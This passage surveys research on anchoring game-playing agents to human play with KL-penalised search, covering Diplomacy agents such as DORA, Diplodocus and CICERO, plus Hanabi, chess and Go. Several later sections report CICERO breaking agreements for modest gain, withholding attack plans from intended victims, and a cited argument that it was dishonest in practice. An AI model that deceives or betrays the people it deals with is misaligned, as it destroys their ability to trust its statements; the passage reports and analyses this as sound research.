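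The chess and Go results differ from Diplomacy's in both prediction and strength. Search predicted people better than imitation did in chess and Go, while penalised search only matched imitation in Diplomacy. Loosening the penalty made the chess and Go programs stronger at every step, whereas in Diplomacy a mild penalty made the agent stronger than unpenalised search. That gain in strength from loosening the penalty is expected in two-player zero-sum games, where an agent loses little by assuming that its opponent plays well.

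Imitation networks have since improved a great deal. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Maia-3 model predicts 57.1% of human chess moves without search, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system, which used search. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the test positions were different. Search probably helped in 2021 partly because the networks were weaker.

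Search still improves predictions of the strongest players' moves, however. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) trained an extra component that uses evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish to adjust the predictions of a smaller version of Maia-3. On fast games by people rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, but for players rated 2500 to 2600, the prediction error fell by less than half a percent. Carlson found the same pattern in Go. The adjustment was learned from human games without an explicit KL penalty, but the results support the earlier conclusion that predicting experts requires some calculation as well as imitation.

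### Where the trade-off begins

In Diplomacy, raising λ from zero to 0.001 made the agent both stronger and more like human players. Raising it further, from 0.001 to 0.1, increased accuracy to the level of imitation but lowered the score against six imitation agents from 52.7% to 21.1%. At 0.01, the agent already scored slightly below unpenalised search. The tested settings were a factor of ten apart, so the best value could lie anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.01.

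With a strong penalty (λ = 0.1), piKL plays better than plain imitation without predicting people less well, but it trails the best setting by more than 30 percentage points. In chess and Go, as c_puct falls from about 2 to 0.5, the programs win more often but predict people less well. At 0.5, they predict people less well than imitation does.

These settings don't carry over between systems, because λ is measured in units of reward. In Hanabi, where a game can be worth 25 points, a λ of 10 preserved the imitation model's accuracy of about 64% and raised the score from 8.8 to 15.2 when both players searched. Without a penalty, accuracy fell to 25%. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) applied a KL penalty while training Hanabi agents, with weights between 0 and 0.7. Agents with a weight of 0.01 ended up much further from the human model than those with a weight of 0.08 or more,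 even though 0.01 was a fairly strong penalty in Diplomacy.

The quality of the anchor matters too. In the driving study by Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained without a penalty reached their destination safely in 96.7% of runs among replayed human traffic. A penalty based on ten minutes of human driving lowered this to 94.1%, while 30 minutes gave 96.8% and 30 hours gave 97.6%. That penalty was applied during training rather than planning, but piKL carries the same risk, because an agent with a poor model of people will copy bad habits and predict the other players badly.

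### No messages and no human opponents

The Diplomacy experiment by Jacob and colleagues involved no messages, so it provides no evidence about keeping an agent's language readable. It also involved no live human opponents. All the strength tests were games between programs, and the human evidence came from recordings.

Prediction accuracy on recorded human games is also limited, because it only measures what the agent would do in positions that people reached. An agent that plays slightly unusually each turn may lead a game into positions that people rarely reach, where the imitation network was trained on few examples. A human ally might find an agent hard to work with even if only a few of its orders were odd, if those came when the two had to coordinate.

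More recently, *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used piKL to generate training targets for a language model that plays no-press Diplomacy by choosing orders one unit at a time. In a pool of programs, with no agent searching during play, the model scored 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for CICERO's move-choosing network. Xu and colleagues estimate that it needed 1.5% as much training data. They evaluated how well the model played but did not test how closely its play resembled people's.

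*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested the approach with people in two large Hanabi experiments. The method combined penalised search with imitation and reinforcement learning, and the resulting agent did better than the usual alternative, an agent trained to play as well as possible alongside a plain imitation policy. The main drawback was that the first step, learning the human policy, required a lot of human data.

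## Self-play in Diplomacy with and without the human anchor

The piKL agent for Diplomacy planned its moves but did not learn from self-play. Self-play could teach an agent to judge positions better than networks trained on human games do, but it could also lead the agent away from the conventions that human allies rely on. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained several no-press agents that differed mainly in how human data constrained their self-play.

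### DipNet: more support orders, less cooperation

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate people, using more than 150,000 online games. They then had copies of it play all seven powers for about 20,000 training updates, rewarding each copy for gaining supply centres and for the final result. This self-play started from the network trained on human games, but nothing else kept it close to human play.

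Self-play barely changed DipNet's overall skill rating, which went from 28.1 to 27.4. One self-play agent playing against six imitation agents won outright in 14.0% of games, while one imitation agent playing against six self-play agents did so in 6.2%.

Its cooperation changed more. Without messages, players cooperate mainly by supporting one another's units, and they also use support orders to signal, for example to propose an alliance. Paquette and colleagues counted how many support orders went to another power's unit, and called such an order effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it.

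| Players | Support orders given to other powers | Share of these that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, DipNet supported other powers more often, but that support was effective about half as often. The share of all support orders that made a difference to another power, found by multiplying the two columns, fell from about 0.75% to 0.48%. The measure is imperfect, because a support order that changes nothing on the board may still work as a signal. But people who could talk gave other powers about as many support orders as people who couldn't, and three times as many of them were effective, so the measure seems to track coordination.

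### DORA: no human data at all

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. The main technical obstacle was the number of possible moves, often more than 10^20 for one player on one turn. In one position from a game against a person, only two of Austria's more than four million legal sets of orders would have destroyed a French army. The human player found one, but an early version of the agent hadn't considered either.

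DORA's training repeated the following steps on each turn of its practice games:

1. A proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. A search looks for an approximate equilibrium among them, using a value network to score the resulting positions.
3. The program alters promising sets by changing the orders of units near one spot on the map, and adds any altered set that scores clearly better.
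4. The players usually move according to the equilibrium. The proposal network learns to suggest the orders the search chose, and the value network learns to predict the score the search found.

In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against five leading human players, including the one ranked first on the website webDiplomacy. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is considered the harder side. After a correction for luck, its average score was 78%. DORA did not need human conventions because this version is a two-player zero-sum game.

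With seven players, DORA did much worse against agents it had not trained with. One DORA scored 11.0%, below an even share of 14.3%, against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that searched one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. One SearchBot against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Agents from two separate DORA training runs, described earlier, also did badly when playing with each other.

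Against six copies of the imitation-trained DipNet, DORA scored 22.8%, which is above an even share of one-seventh. A newer imitation network with no search or self-play scored 23.4%, so DORA's self-play training gave it no advantage over imitating human players against these opponents.

### Starting from human play delays the drift

Bakhtin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, starting self-play with networks trained on human games, in an agent called DNVI. They also built DNVI-NPU, in which the original human-trained network kept proposing the moves for every self-play game. A second proposal network learned from those games, but the agent used it only afterwards, when playing other agents. The self-play games were therefore limited to moves that people might consider, though the search could still choose freely among them.

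The table gives the score of one agent against six SearchBots at different points in training. The standard errors are about 2 percentage points.

| Agent | 50,000 updates | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNVI | – | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 34.3% | 28.4% |

Networks of the same design that were trained on human data and used search, but had no self-play, scored 13.9%. Self-play therefore helped a great deal at first, but longer training then made the agents worse against human-like opponents. DNVI-NPU's decline is clearer than DNVI's, which is within the margin of error in the table. However, DNVI's score also fell from 30.6% to 25.3% against six DipNets.

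Keeping the human proposals during self-play slowed the loss but did not stop it, probably because the value network was still learning from games in which no player had to choose as people do. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by stopping training early, but this also gives up whatever useful skill further training would have added.

### Diplodocus: an anchor that never moves

To train Diplodocus in 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues again started with networks trained on human games, but this time they used piKL's penalised search in every practice game. The anchor policy was a network trained on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy, using only moves by the top half of rated players. This network stayed frozen, so its pull toward human play remained constant even if training gradually overwrote the human starting point.

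They also replaced piKL's single λ with a spread of values and called the method DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". When Diplodocus plans a move, each simulated player draws a λ at random in every round of the search. The draw is equally likely to be 0.1 (the closest to human play), 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. The spread can represent a population of players with different skills, or uncertainty about how carefully someone will play on this turn.

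Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ fixed at 0.0001. The simulation assumes that the other players don't know this and expect its λ to come from the same distribution as theirs. On the first turn, the agent uses larger λ values and plays at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

The two versions of Diplodocus were named after the λ values used in self-play. Diplodocus-High trained with 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. After training, both used the same search settings.

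### Expecting human play without copying it

Diplodocus is a compromise between three simpler designs. An imitation agent copies people, including their mistakes. An agent like DORA tries to maximize its score and assumes that everyone else does too, so it may expect conventions that no human follows. A best response to imitation also tries to maximize its score, but assumes that everyone else behaves exactly like the imitation network.

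An imitation network makes some serious blunders more often than people do, and a best response to an imitation network learns to exploit them.

Suppose the imitation network assigns a 10% probability to a neighbour leaving a supply centre undefended, a mistake that would lower the neighbour's score by 0.05. The agent can attack the centre, which gains it 0.20 if the centre is undefended and loses it 0.01 otherwise. If the neighbour plays as the network predicts, the attack gains 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.011 on average, so the best response is to attack.

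Under DiL-piKL, the predicted chance of the blunder depends on the neighbour's λ. At λ = 0.1, it falls from 10% to about 6%, and at the three smaller values it is below 0.1%, which gives an average of about 1.6%. The gamble is now worth about −0.007, so Diplodocus declines it.

The same calculation preserves human conventions. Suppose the neighbour can support an attack by either of the agent's two armies, with equal benefit to itself, and people choose the northern army 80% of the time. Because the options are equally valuable, the forecast is 80% at every λ, and the agent can plan to attack from the north. Search without a human anchor could settle on either army. DiL-piKL therefore discounts human habits that lower a player's expected value but keeps those that only select among equally good options, which allies need to share to coordinate.

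The spread of λ values also leads the value network to predict how a position will turn out if play is broadly human but has fewer blunders than the imitation network makes. CICERO's value function later came from similar self-play.

### Results against programs and people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games against a pool of other programs, drawing all seven players at random. They then entered four of the agents in a tournament with people. The table shows average scores, with standard errors of 1 percentage point in the pool and 3 to 4 points in the tournament.

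| Agent | How human data constrained self-play | Pool of programs | Tournament with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting networks only | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks, human move proposals | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Opponents imitate people, agent plays freely | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |

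In the pool, both versions of Diplodocus beat BRBot, the best response to imitation, by at least 10 points and DNVI by at least 13. The comparison with DNVI is the most informative about the anchor, because both agents began with human-trained networks and had the same network design. However, the pool favoured Diplodocus. Four of its eight programs used DiL-piKL with human-trained networks, and a fifth had trained by a version of the same self-play method, so these five behaved much as Diplodocus assumed others would.

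The anchor mattered most during training. DiL-piKL gave little or no improvement over ordinary Hedge when it was used only during play, on networks trained by imitation, but it helped a great deal on networks that had trained with it.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. Everyone was anonymous. The people knew that one of the seven players was an agent but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion.

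Diplodocus-High ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games, according to an Elo rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents and the power each player was assigned. A person who averaged 25% over 13 games came second, and Diplodocus-Low came third. BRBot was sixth and DORA 32nd. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played two games and the other played one.

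Diplodocus-High scored 27% ± 4% and DORA 13% ± 3%, a gap nearly three times its standard error. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is only 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or show that Diplodocus outplays the best humans. The tournament is therefore fairly strong evidence that an agent needs human data to play well with humans, but the evidence for this particular way of using the data comes mostly from the games between programs. DORA still scored close to an even share, so ignoring human conventions made it a mediocre player rather than a hopeless one.

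The contractor running the tournament also mistakenly stopped many of the first 80 or so games too early, between the game years 1909 and 1911. To keep games short, each was supposed to stop at random from 1909 onwards, with a 20% chance each year and a 40% chance from 1913. The agents had trained for this schedule and the people had been told about it, so both sides were planning for longer games. It is hard to say which side the mistake hurt.

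### What three experts thought of the agents

Because scores alone can't show whether people would want an agent as an ally, Bakhtin and colleagues gave three expert players 28 tournament games each, seven per agent, with the agents' names hidden. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two preferred to cooperate with Diplodocus-Low and one with Diplodocus-High.

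They agreed much less on the details. The expert who preferred Diplodocus-High called Diplodocus-Low very weak and thought it abandoned its own position for doubtful adventures, while the other two called it exceptional and very strong. One of these two said Diplodocus-High was the agent they would least like to work with, described it as "practical" and "boring", and doubted that its style would hold up in games with messages. The other complained that it kept pursuing an alliance with its favoured partner even when that player was attacking it. These answers are best treated as impressions, because there were only three judges, who each saw different games and never played alongside the agents in this exercise.

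The experts' criticisms of the other two agents fit the way those agents were trained. DORA fought too many neighbours at once, and one expert noted that it didn't account for people's vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. BRBot's tactics were decent, but it scattered support orders among all the other powers, including some that would have helped a rival take BRBot's own centres. An imitation network might respond well to such offers, but one expert pointed out that people treat an alliance offered to everybody as no offer at all.

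### Score and human prediction accuracy during training

Bakhtin and colleagues also measured the agents' strength and resemblance to people during training. They tested strength against six copies of HedgeBot, a search agent built on networks trained on human data. As in the piKL study, they measured resemblance by how often the agent's most probable move matched the human one, using each agent's proposal network and about 630 unseen games.

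DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High's score against human-like opponents rose substantially while its accuracy in predicting human moves stayed high, and it finished far ahead of both agents on each measure. Self-play without a human anchor therefore made DORA and DNVI less human-like and left them weaker than Diplodocus-High against human-like opponents.

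However, the accuracy figures describe the network before any search. That network learned from moves chosen at λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, whereas Diplodocus plays at 0.0001. The curves show that self-play didn't move the network away from human play, but they overstate how often the finished agent would make the human move. One expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low made some moves that were stronger than those a person would have made.

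### The same method in Hanabi

In Hanabi, hints work as a small language, and a partner loses points when an agent uses them unusually. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between people and three older programs. Judging by the literal content of the hints, about 40% of people's plays should have failed with each program. The failure rate was 34.4% with a program that did not account for what its partner would infer from a hint, and as low as 14.4% with one that did.

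The Hanabi agent in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* was trained much like Diplodocus. It played alongside a model of people that used a range of λ values, and it was penalised for departing from human play. In single games with 56 people of mixed ability, the agent averaged 17.2 points out of 25, compared with 16.7 for an ordinary best response to imitation and 14.5 for human experts who had not met their partners before. The gap between the two agents was well within the margin of error. When experts played repeatedly with both agents, they averaged 22.2 points with the penalised agent and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097), and reached the maximum score in 31.9% and 22.5% of games (p = 0.058). As in the Diplomacy tournament, the results favour the penalised agent over a best response but are not conclusive.

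*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* later isolated the effect of the penalty. An imitation policy predicted 67% of human moves and averaged 19.5 points when paired with a copy of itself. The policy trained by self-play without the penalty predicted only 33%, and it scored well with its own copy but coordinated badly with the original imitation policy. A moderate penalty kept accuracy at about 60% and produced the highest self-play score, 23.4.

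That result depended on more than 100,000 human games. When trained by the same method on only a small public set of games, an agent averaged 12.8 points with simulated human partners, while an agent trained with no human data averaged 21.0. The second agent first learned to take hints literally and then built up further meanings in stages. Hanabi's rules give every hint a literal meaning to start from, but no such rules fix the meaning of words in a negotiation.

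## How CICERO tied its messages to its plans

Agents that played no-press Diplomacy did not exchange messages. CICERO, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game, sending and receiving an average of 292 messages per game. A KL penalty kept its moves close to human play, both during self-play and while it planned in live games. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned only by imitating 12.9 million messages from human games, without any game reward.

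CICERO's messages were based on intents, which Bakhtin and colleagues define in the CICERO paper as sets of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to. The planner chooses the intent, and the language model puts it into words. If CICERO plans to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The Craigslist negotiator of He and colleagues worked in a similar way, choosing a dialogue act and then a sentence.

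### One turn, from the board to a message

CICERO goes through these steps to produce a message:

1. A network that imitates human players reads the board and CICERO's conversations and predicts every player's orders.
2. A piKL search adjusts the predictions according to how much each move would benefit the player making it, and the planner then picks CICERO's own orders.
3. The planner completes the intent by adding the orders it would like the recipient to give.
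4. The language model writes several candidate messages from the intent.
5. Filters discard candidates that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would weaken CICERO's position.
6. CICERO sends one of the remaining messages. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its latest orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the replanning with a game in which CICERO, as France, is locked in a fight with England that both would do better to end. CICERO asks England, "Do you want to call this fight off?", and suggests that England turn on Russia while France deals with Italy. The paper shows how three possible replies change CICERO's plan:

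- England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses because it expects a betrayal. CICERO now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, so it attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast.
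- England agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would make it too vulnerable.

In the third case, CICERO accepts part of a friendly proposal but ignores the part that would hurt it. This would be difficult for an agent that only imitated people.

### Planning around private conversations

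The imitation network in the first step supplies the anchor policy. The anchor policies in no-press Diplomacy took only the board and past moves as input. CICERO's also takes messages, so what players write changes what CICERO predicts they will do.

By itself, the network is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which it gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. Russia wanted the army to go to Belgium and thanked England for agreeing to send it there, although England had agreed to nothing. The network then gave Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, players mostly write such thanks after a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a player could get an imitation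 agent to leave Paris by saying they were glad it had agreed to go.

piKL makes this trick much less effective because it also considers what each move is worth. A false thank-you can raise the human probability of a bad move, but the move's low value pulls the probability down again. CICERO handles other players' promises in the same way. It doesn't try to decide whether a message is a lie. It estimates what people usually do after such a conversation and whether this player would gain by doing something else.

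In no-press Diplomacy, the search covers all seven players at once, but private messages complicate this. If CICERO, as Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, the simulated France shouldn't be able to react, because the real France hasn't seen the message. CICERO therefore runs a separate search with each of the other six players, using only the conversation it has had with that player. Each search lasts 256 rounds, and a policy learned in self-play supplies the moves of the remaining five players.

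Separate forecasts miss any coordination between the other players. For example, Germany may have privately agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. CICERO can't predict which, but the two countries' orders should match. To allow for this, it draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate forecasts and gives more weight to those whose orders are likely to occur together under the self-play policy.

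CICERO then chooses the set of orders a with the highest value of:

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected score from orders a, and τ(a) is the probability the anchor gives those orders given the conversation. This is the KL penalty from piKL applied to a single choice, because an agent that always plays a has a KL divergence of ln(1/τ(a)) from the anchor. If the anchor gives one option ten times the probability of another, the less likely option must be worth at least 0.003 · ln 10 more to be chosen, or about 0.7 percentage points of score.

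This tie is weak, but it also affects whether CICERO keeps its promises. Once CICERO has agreed to pull back its fleet, the anchor gives that move a higher probability, because people often do what they say they will. The penalty therefore favours keeping the agreement when the alternatives are worth about the same, but CICERO can still break it for a modest gain.

Brown and colleagues give these anchor strengths:

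| Where the penalty acts | λ |
|---|---|
| Self-play training | 0.03 |
| Predicting other players in live games | Six values from 0.001 to 0.3, equally likely |
| Choosing CICERO's own orders | 0.003 |

The spread of values for other players follows the method Bakhtin and colleagues developed for Diplodocus, and most of the values are again larger than CICERO's own. CICERO therefore predicts that other players will stay closer to what they have said than it stays to its own messages. CICERO scales these base values with the uncertainty of the position, because people seemed less sensitive to small differences in expected value when a lot could still change. Like Diplodocus, it also raises them on the first turn, by a factor of ten.

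CICERO also chooses from a wider range of moves than the original piKL agent, whose options all came from an imitation network. It collects 30 sets of orders per player from the anchor and 30 from the self-play policy, which may produce strong moves that people overlook. It then keeps the 35 to which the anchor assigns the highest probability, so a move that people would almost never make can still drop out before the search begins.

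### Self-play without conversations

Human games alone are poor training data for the value network that CICERO's planner uses, because they provide only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence of the value of any one position in it. Self-play can supply far more games, but people talk between moves, and simulating those conversations would have required a very large amount of computation.

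Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by noticing that players' conversations affect how closely their moves are coordinated. Suppose France attacks Ruhr in half of games and Munich in the other half, and Germany supports an attack on each equally often. If they choose independently, Germany's support matches France's attack in 50% of games. If they can talk, it might match in 90%. A network will learn this difference without access to the messages if it predicts both players' orders together, but not if it predicts each player's orders separately.

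The researchers trained a network of this second kind to imitate the orders of all seven players jointly and used it as a fixed anchor in self-play. Their method, CoShar piKL, gives each combination of orders a probability:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ )

Now a is a combination of all the players' orders, τ(a) is its probability under the joint human policy, and the sum adds up the value of each player's orders to that player. In the example, the two matching combinations start with a probability of 0.45 each under the human policy, and the two mismatched ones with 0.05 each. If all the orders are equally valuable, these probabilities don't change, and the simulated players still match 90% of the time without exchanging messages.

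Seven players with 35 options each can produce about 64 billion combinations, so the researchers used an approximation. On each turn of a practice game, they drew samples from the formula and moved the policy network a small step towards them. The value network learned to predict the resulting scores.

To test whether the joint anchor helped, Brown and colleagues compared value networks. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent using CICERO's value network scored 55%, while one using a network trained by Diplodocus's method, which treats players as independent, scored 47%. In a pool of agents that didn't coordinate, the first agent scored 22% and the second 26%. Training CICERO to expect the effects of private talk therefore lowered its score in games without any.

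CICERO's self-play involved no dialogue, so the reward changed only the networks that evaluate positions and suggest moves. CICERO could not learn from the reward that a particular phrase wins games, which prevented the kind of drift from ordinary English seen in the 2017 Facebook agents.

### Labelling human messages with intents

The language model learned from 40,408 games that included messages, all played on the website webDiplomacy. It learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating. In live games, Meta set the rating to the top bracket, roughly the best 20% of players, so that the model would imitate stronger players.

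To train the model to follow a plan, the researchers also had to label each human message with the intent behind it. The game records show which orders players submitted but not what they intended when they wrote each message. The submitted orders would be the wrong labels if a player lied or changed plans later in the turn. If England promised France support and then attacked, the promise would be labeled "attack France". The language model would learn from enough such examples to promise support when its plan was to attack.

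Instead, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate network, the intent model, to infer the moves that a conversation pointed to. They did this in three stages:

1. They removed turns that probably involved lies. A language model estimated how likely players were to open the next turn with complaints such as "you lied to me last turn", and the researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
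2. They trained the intent model on the remaining "truthful" turns to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation.
3. To label a message, they showed the intent model the conversation up to that message and added a line from each player saying that they had entered those orders. This made the model predict moves as if both had just agreed.

The researchers checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. A basic version of the intent model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a network that had already learned Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the agreement lines raised it to 93%, and removing the suspected lies raised it to 97%.

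Only the intent model was trained on the truthful subset. The language model learned from all the messages, including the lies, each labeled to match its content. England's false promise of support would carry the label "support France", so the model would learn to write such a promise when the plan was to give support.

### Choosing what to propose

During a game, the planner supplies the intent. CICERO's half is always the orders it currently plans to play. For the recipient's half, CICERO looks for orders that the recipient might accept and that would help CICERO. Orders qualify if they are at least a tenth as probable as the recipient's most likely orders, both in the piKL forecast and in a model of what people tend to propose in such conversations. For instance, if England's most likely orders have a probability of 0.4 in the forecast, other orders need at least 0.04 there. CICERO picks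 the qualifying orders that give it the highest expected score.

The requirement that CICERO propose only orders people might propose also ties the content of its messages to human behavior. It keeps CICERO from suggesting things that would sound strange and keeps the language model close to situations it learned from. But it also means CICERO will rarely propose a deal that is good for both sides if people wouldn't think of it.

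Writing from its real plan helps CICERO coordinate with allies, but a message to an enemy based on a planned attack may reveal the attack. People seldom tell a victim what is coming, so the language model also had few training examples of how to write with a hostile plan in mind.

In one example in the paper, CICERO, playing England, plans to take Norway and move a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, wrote in a December 2022 Reddit discussion (where the team posted as MetaAI_Official) that CICERO always gives the language model the action it intends to take but might strategically withhold details from a player it plans to attack. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that CICERO was not honest in practice.

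Intents contain only moves, so CICERO's planner can't decide to ask a question, explain a decision or reveal a secret to win someone's trust. The language model may still do these things because it imitates people, but the planner doesn't direct it to. The researchers considered intents that would set a message's tone or cover other players' moves, but rejected them because they are harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to take the model outside its training data. The planner also considers only how a message will affect the current turn, not how it will affect relationships over the rest of the game.

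CICERO also relies partly on imitation to decide when to write. A network trained on human games predicts whether a player would send another message. But average players write too little. The top 5% send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn, so the researchers added rules that make CICERO try to contact everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years and, in later years, anyone it seeks to cooperate with that turn.

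### Did intents improve the messages?

Bakhtin and colleagues had two expert players rate unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations. The first version received only the conversation, the second also received the board state and recent orders, and the third, which CICERO used, also received an intent.

| Language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
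|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| With the game state | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| With the game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

"High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average person would write, so a message could fail this test and still be perfectly usable.

The full model matched the plan in 117 of 126 situations, compared with 96 for the model that saw only the conversation. The intents account for about 10 of the 17 percentage points gained, and the game state for the rest. The share of high-quality messages also rose by 17 points, about 8 of them from the intents. With so few situations, the gain in quality from intents alone is uncertain, though the combined gain is fairly clear.

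Both experts were authors on the paper and had chosen the situations for being interesting. They knew that a model had written every message but not which model. The ratings are therefore good evidence about which version was better, but weaker evidence about how often CICERO made mistakes in ordinary play.

The drop in perplexity from 7.94 to 7.70 shows that the language model used the intents, as Brown and colleagues conclude. It does not show that the messages the language model wrote became more human, because the intent labels came from a model that had already read the message to be predicted, so they contained hints about its content.

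### What the filters caught and what they cost

Even the best version wrote messages that contradicted the plan in 7% of the rated situations and the state of the board in 13%. CICERO sent about 130 messages per game, and one absurd message could lose it an ally, so it ran every candidate message through a series of filters.

The largest filter used 16 classifiers to detect nonsense, each trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones. The researchers made the corrupted messages by swapping the names of countries and places, having a weaker model fill in missing words without access to the board, or removing earlier messages so that a reply no longer followed. CICERO rejected a candidate message if its nonsense score from any classifier exceeded that classifier's limit. On 362 messages labelled by experts, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense.

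The filter also rejected many sensible messages. In live games it rejected 53% of the messages that the language model wrote. The 1,448 messages used to set its limits give an idea of how many of these were sensible. Experts had labelled 348 of the 1,448 as nonsense. The filter caught 90% of those but rejected 63% of all the messages, so about 600 of the roughly 915 it rejected were sensible.

A filter like this can also make an agent bland, because a detailed plan offers more chances for error than a message such as "ok". The researchers chose classifiers that limited this problem. In their tests, the filter shortened the median message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. A simpler approach, rejecting any message containing a word to which the language model assigned a low probability, reduced variety more. Any method that scores text by its probability under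 a model of human writing, including a KL penalty on words, carries the same risk.

Another filter checked whether a message fitted CICERO's plan. It rejected a message if including it noticeably lowered the probability that a network trained to predict moves from conversations gave to CICERO's intended orders. Among 1,013 messages from earlier games, annotators had found 20 that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected nearly 240 of the others (24%). An expert who reviewed its decisions in five self-play games said most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions, but many were bad or "generic waffle" and the conversations were better without them.

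The value filter was meant to keep CICERO from leaking its plans to an enemy. For each of eight candidate messages, CICERO ran piKL again to predict how the recipient would play after reading it, then estimated its own score if it played its planned orders against that response. A message that warned England of an attack would receive a low value because England would defend better. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.7 percentage points of score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO dropped the bottom three and chose at random among the rest. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time.

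This is the only step where CICERO uses an estimate of the game score to choose between different wordings of the same intent. The language model doesn't learn from the choice, much like the frozen captioner in the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues. The effect was modest. When experts had a preference between a selected message and a rejected one, they favored the selected one 62% of the time. Always sending the highest-valued message would have influenced the wording more, but the researchers removed only the lowest-valued messages to avoid restricting the dialogue too much.

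Simple rules removed about another 15% of raw messages, most of them very short. Short messages were a problem because the language model imitates the style of its own earlier messages, so one dull reply tends to lead to more. Other rules blocked exact repetitions, insults and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", that people often use on the site but CICERO could only use to make things up.

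Some errors still got through. In one test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later said it didn't like that move. Italy pointed out that Austria had suggested it.

### Ablations in games with messages

Brown and colleagues also removed parts of CICERO and had each altered version play 280 simulated games against six copies of another agent. The imitation agent in the table chose its moves and intents by copying people.

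| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Value network trained on human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
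| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Removing the intents and filters didn't lower the score, although the experts' ratings suggest that it made the messages worse. The imitation agents responded to the number of messages much more than to their content. They had learned from human games that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so an agent could get them to cooperate by writing a lot. Extra messages gained little against CICERO because of its planning.

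Tests between programs are therefore a poor guide to how useful the messages were. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, which reports 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either CICERO's normal ones, only those about game actions, or random ones from old games. Copies that sent only messages about game actions did best, but they gained just 0.2 supply centres more than copies that sent random messages, and the margin of error included zero. People would probably react badly to random messages. The CICERO team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said it had not tested a version without intents on people because it expected such an agent to frustrate them and reveal itself as an AI.

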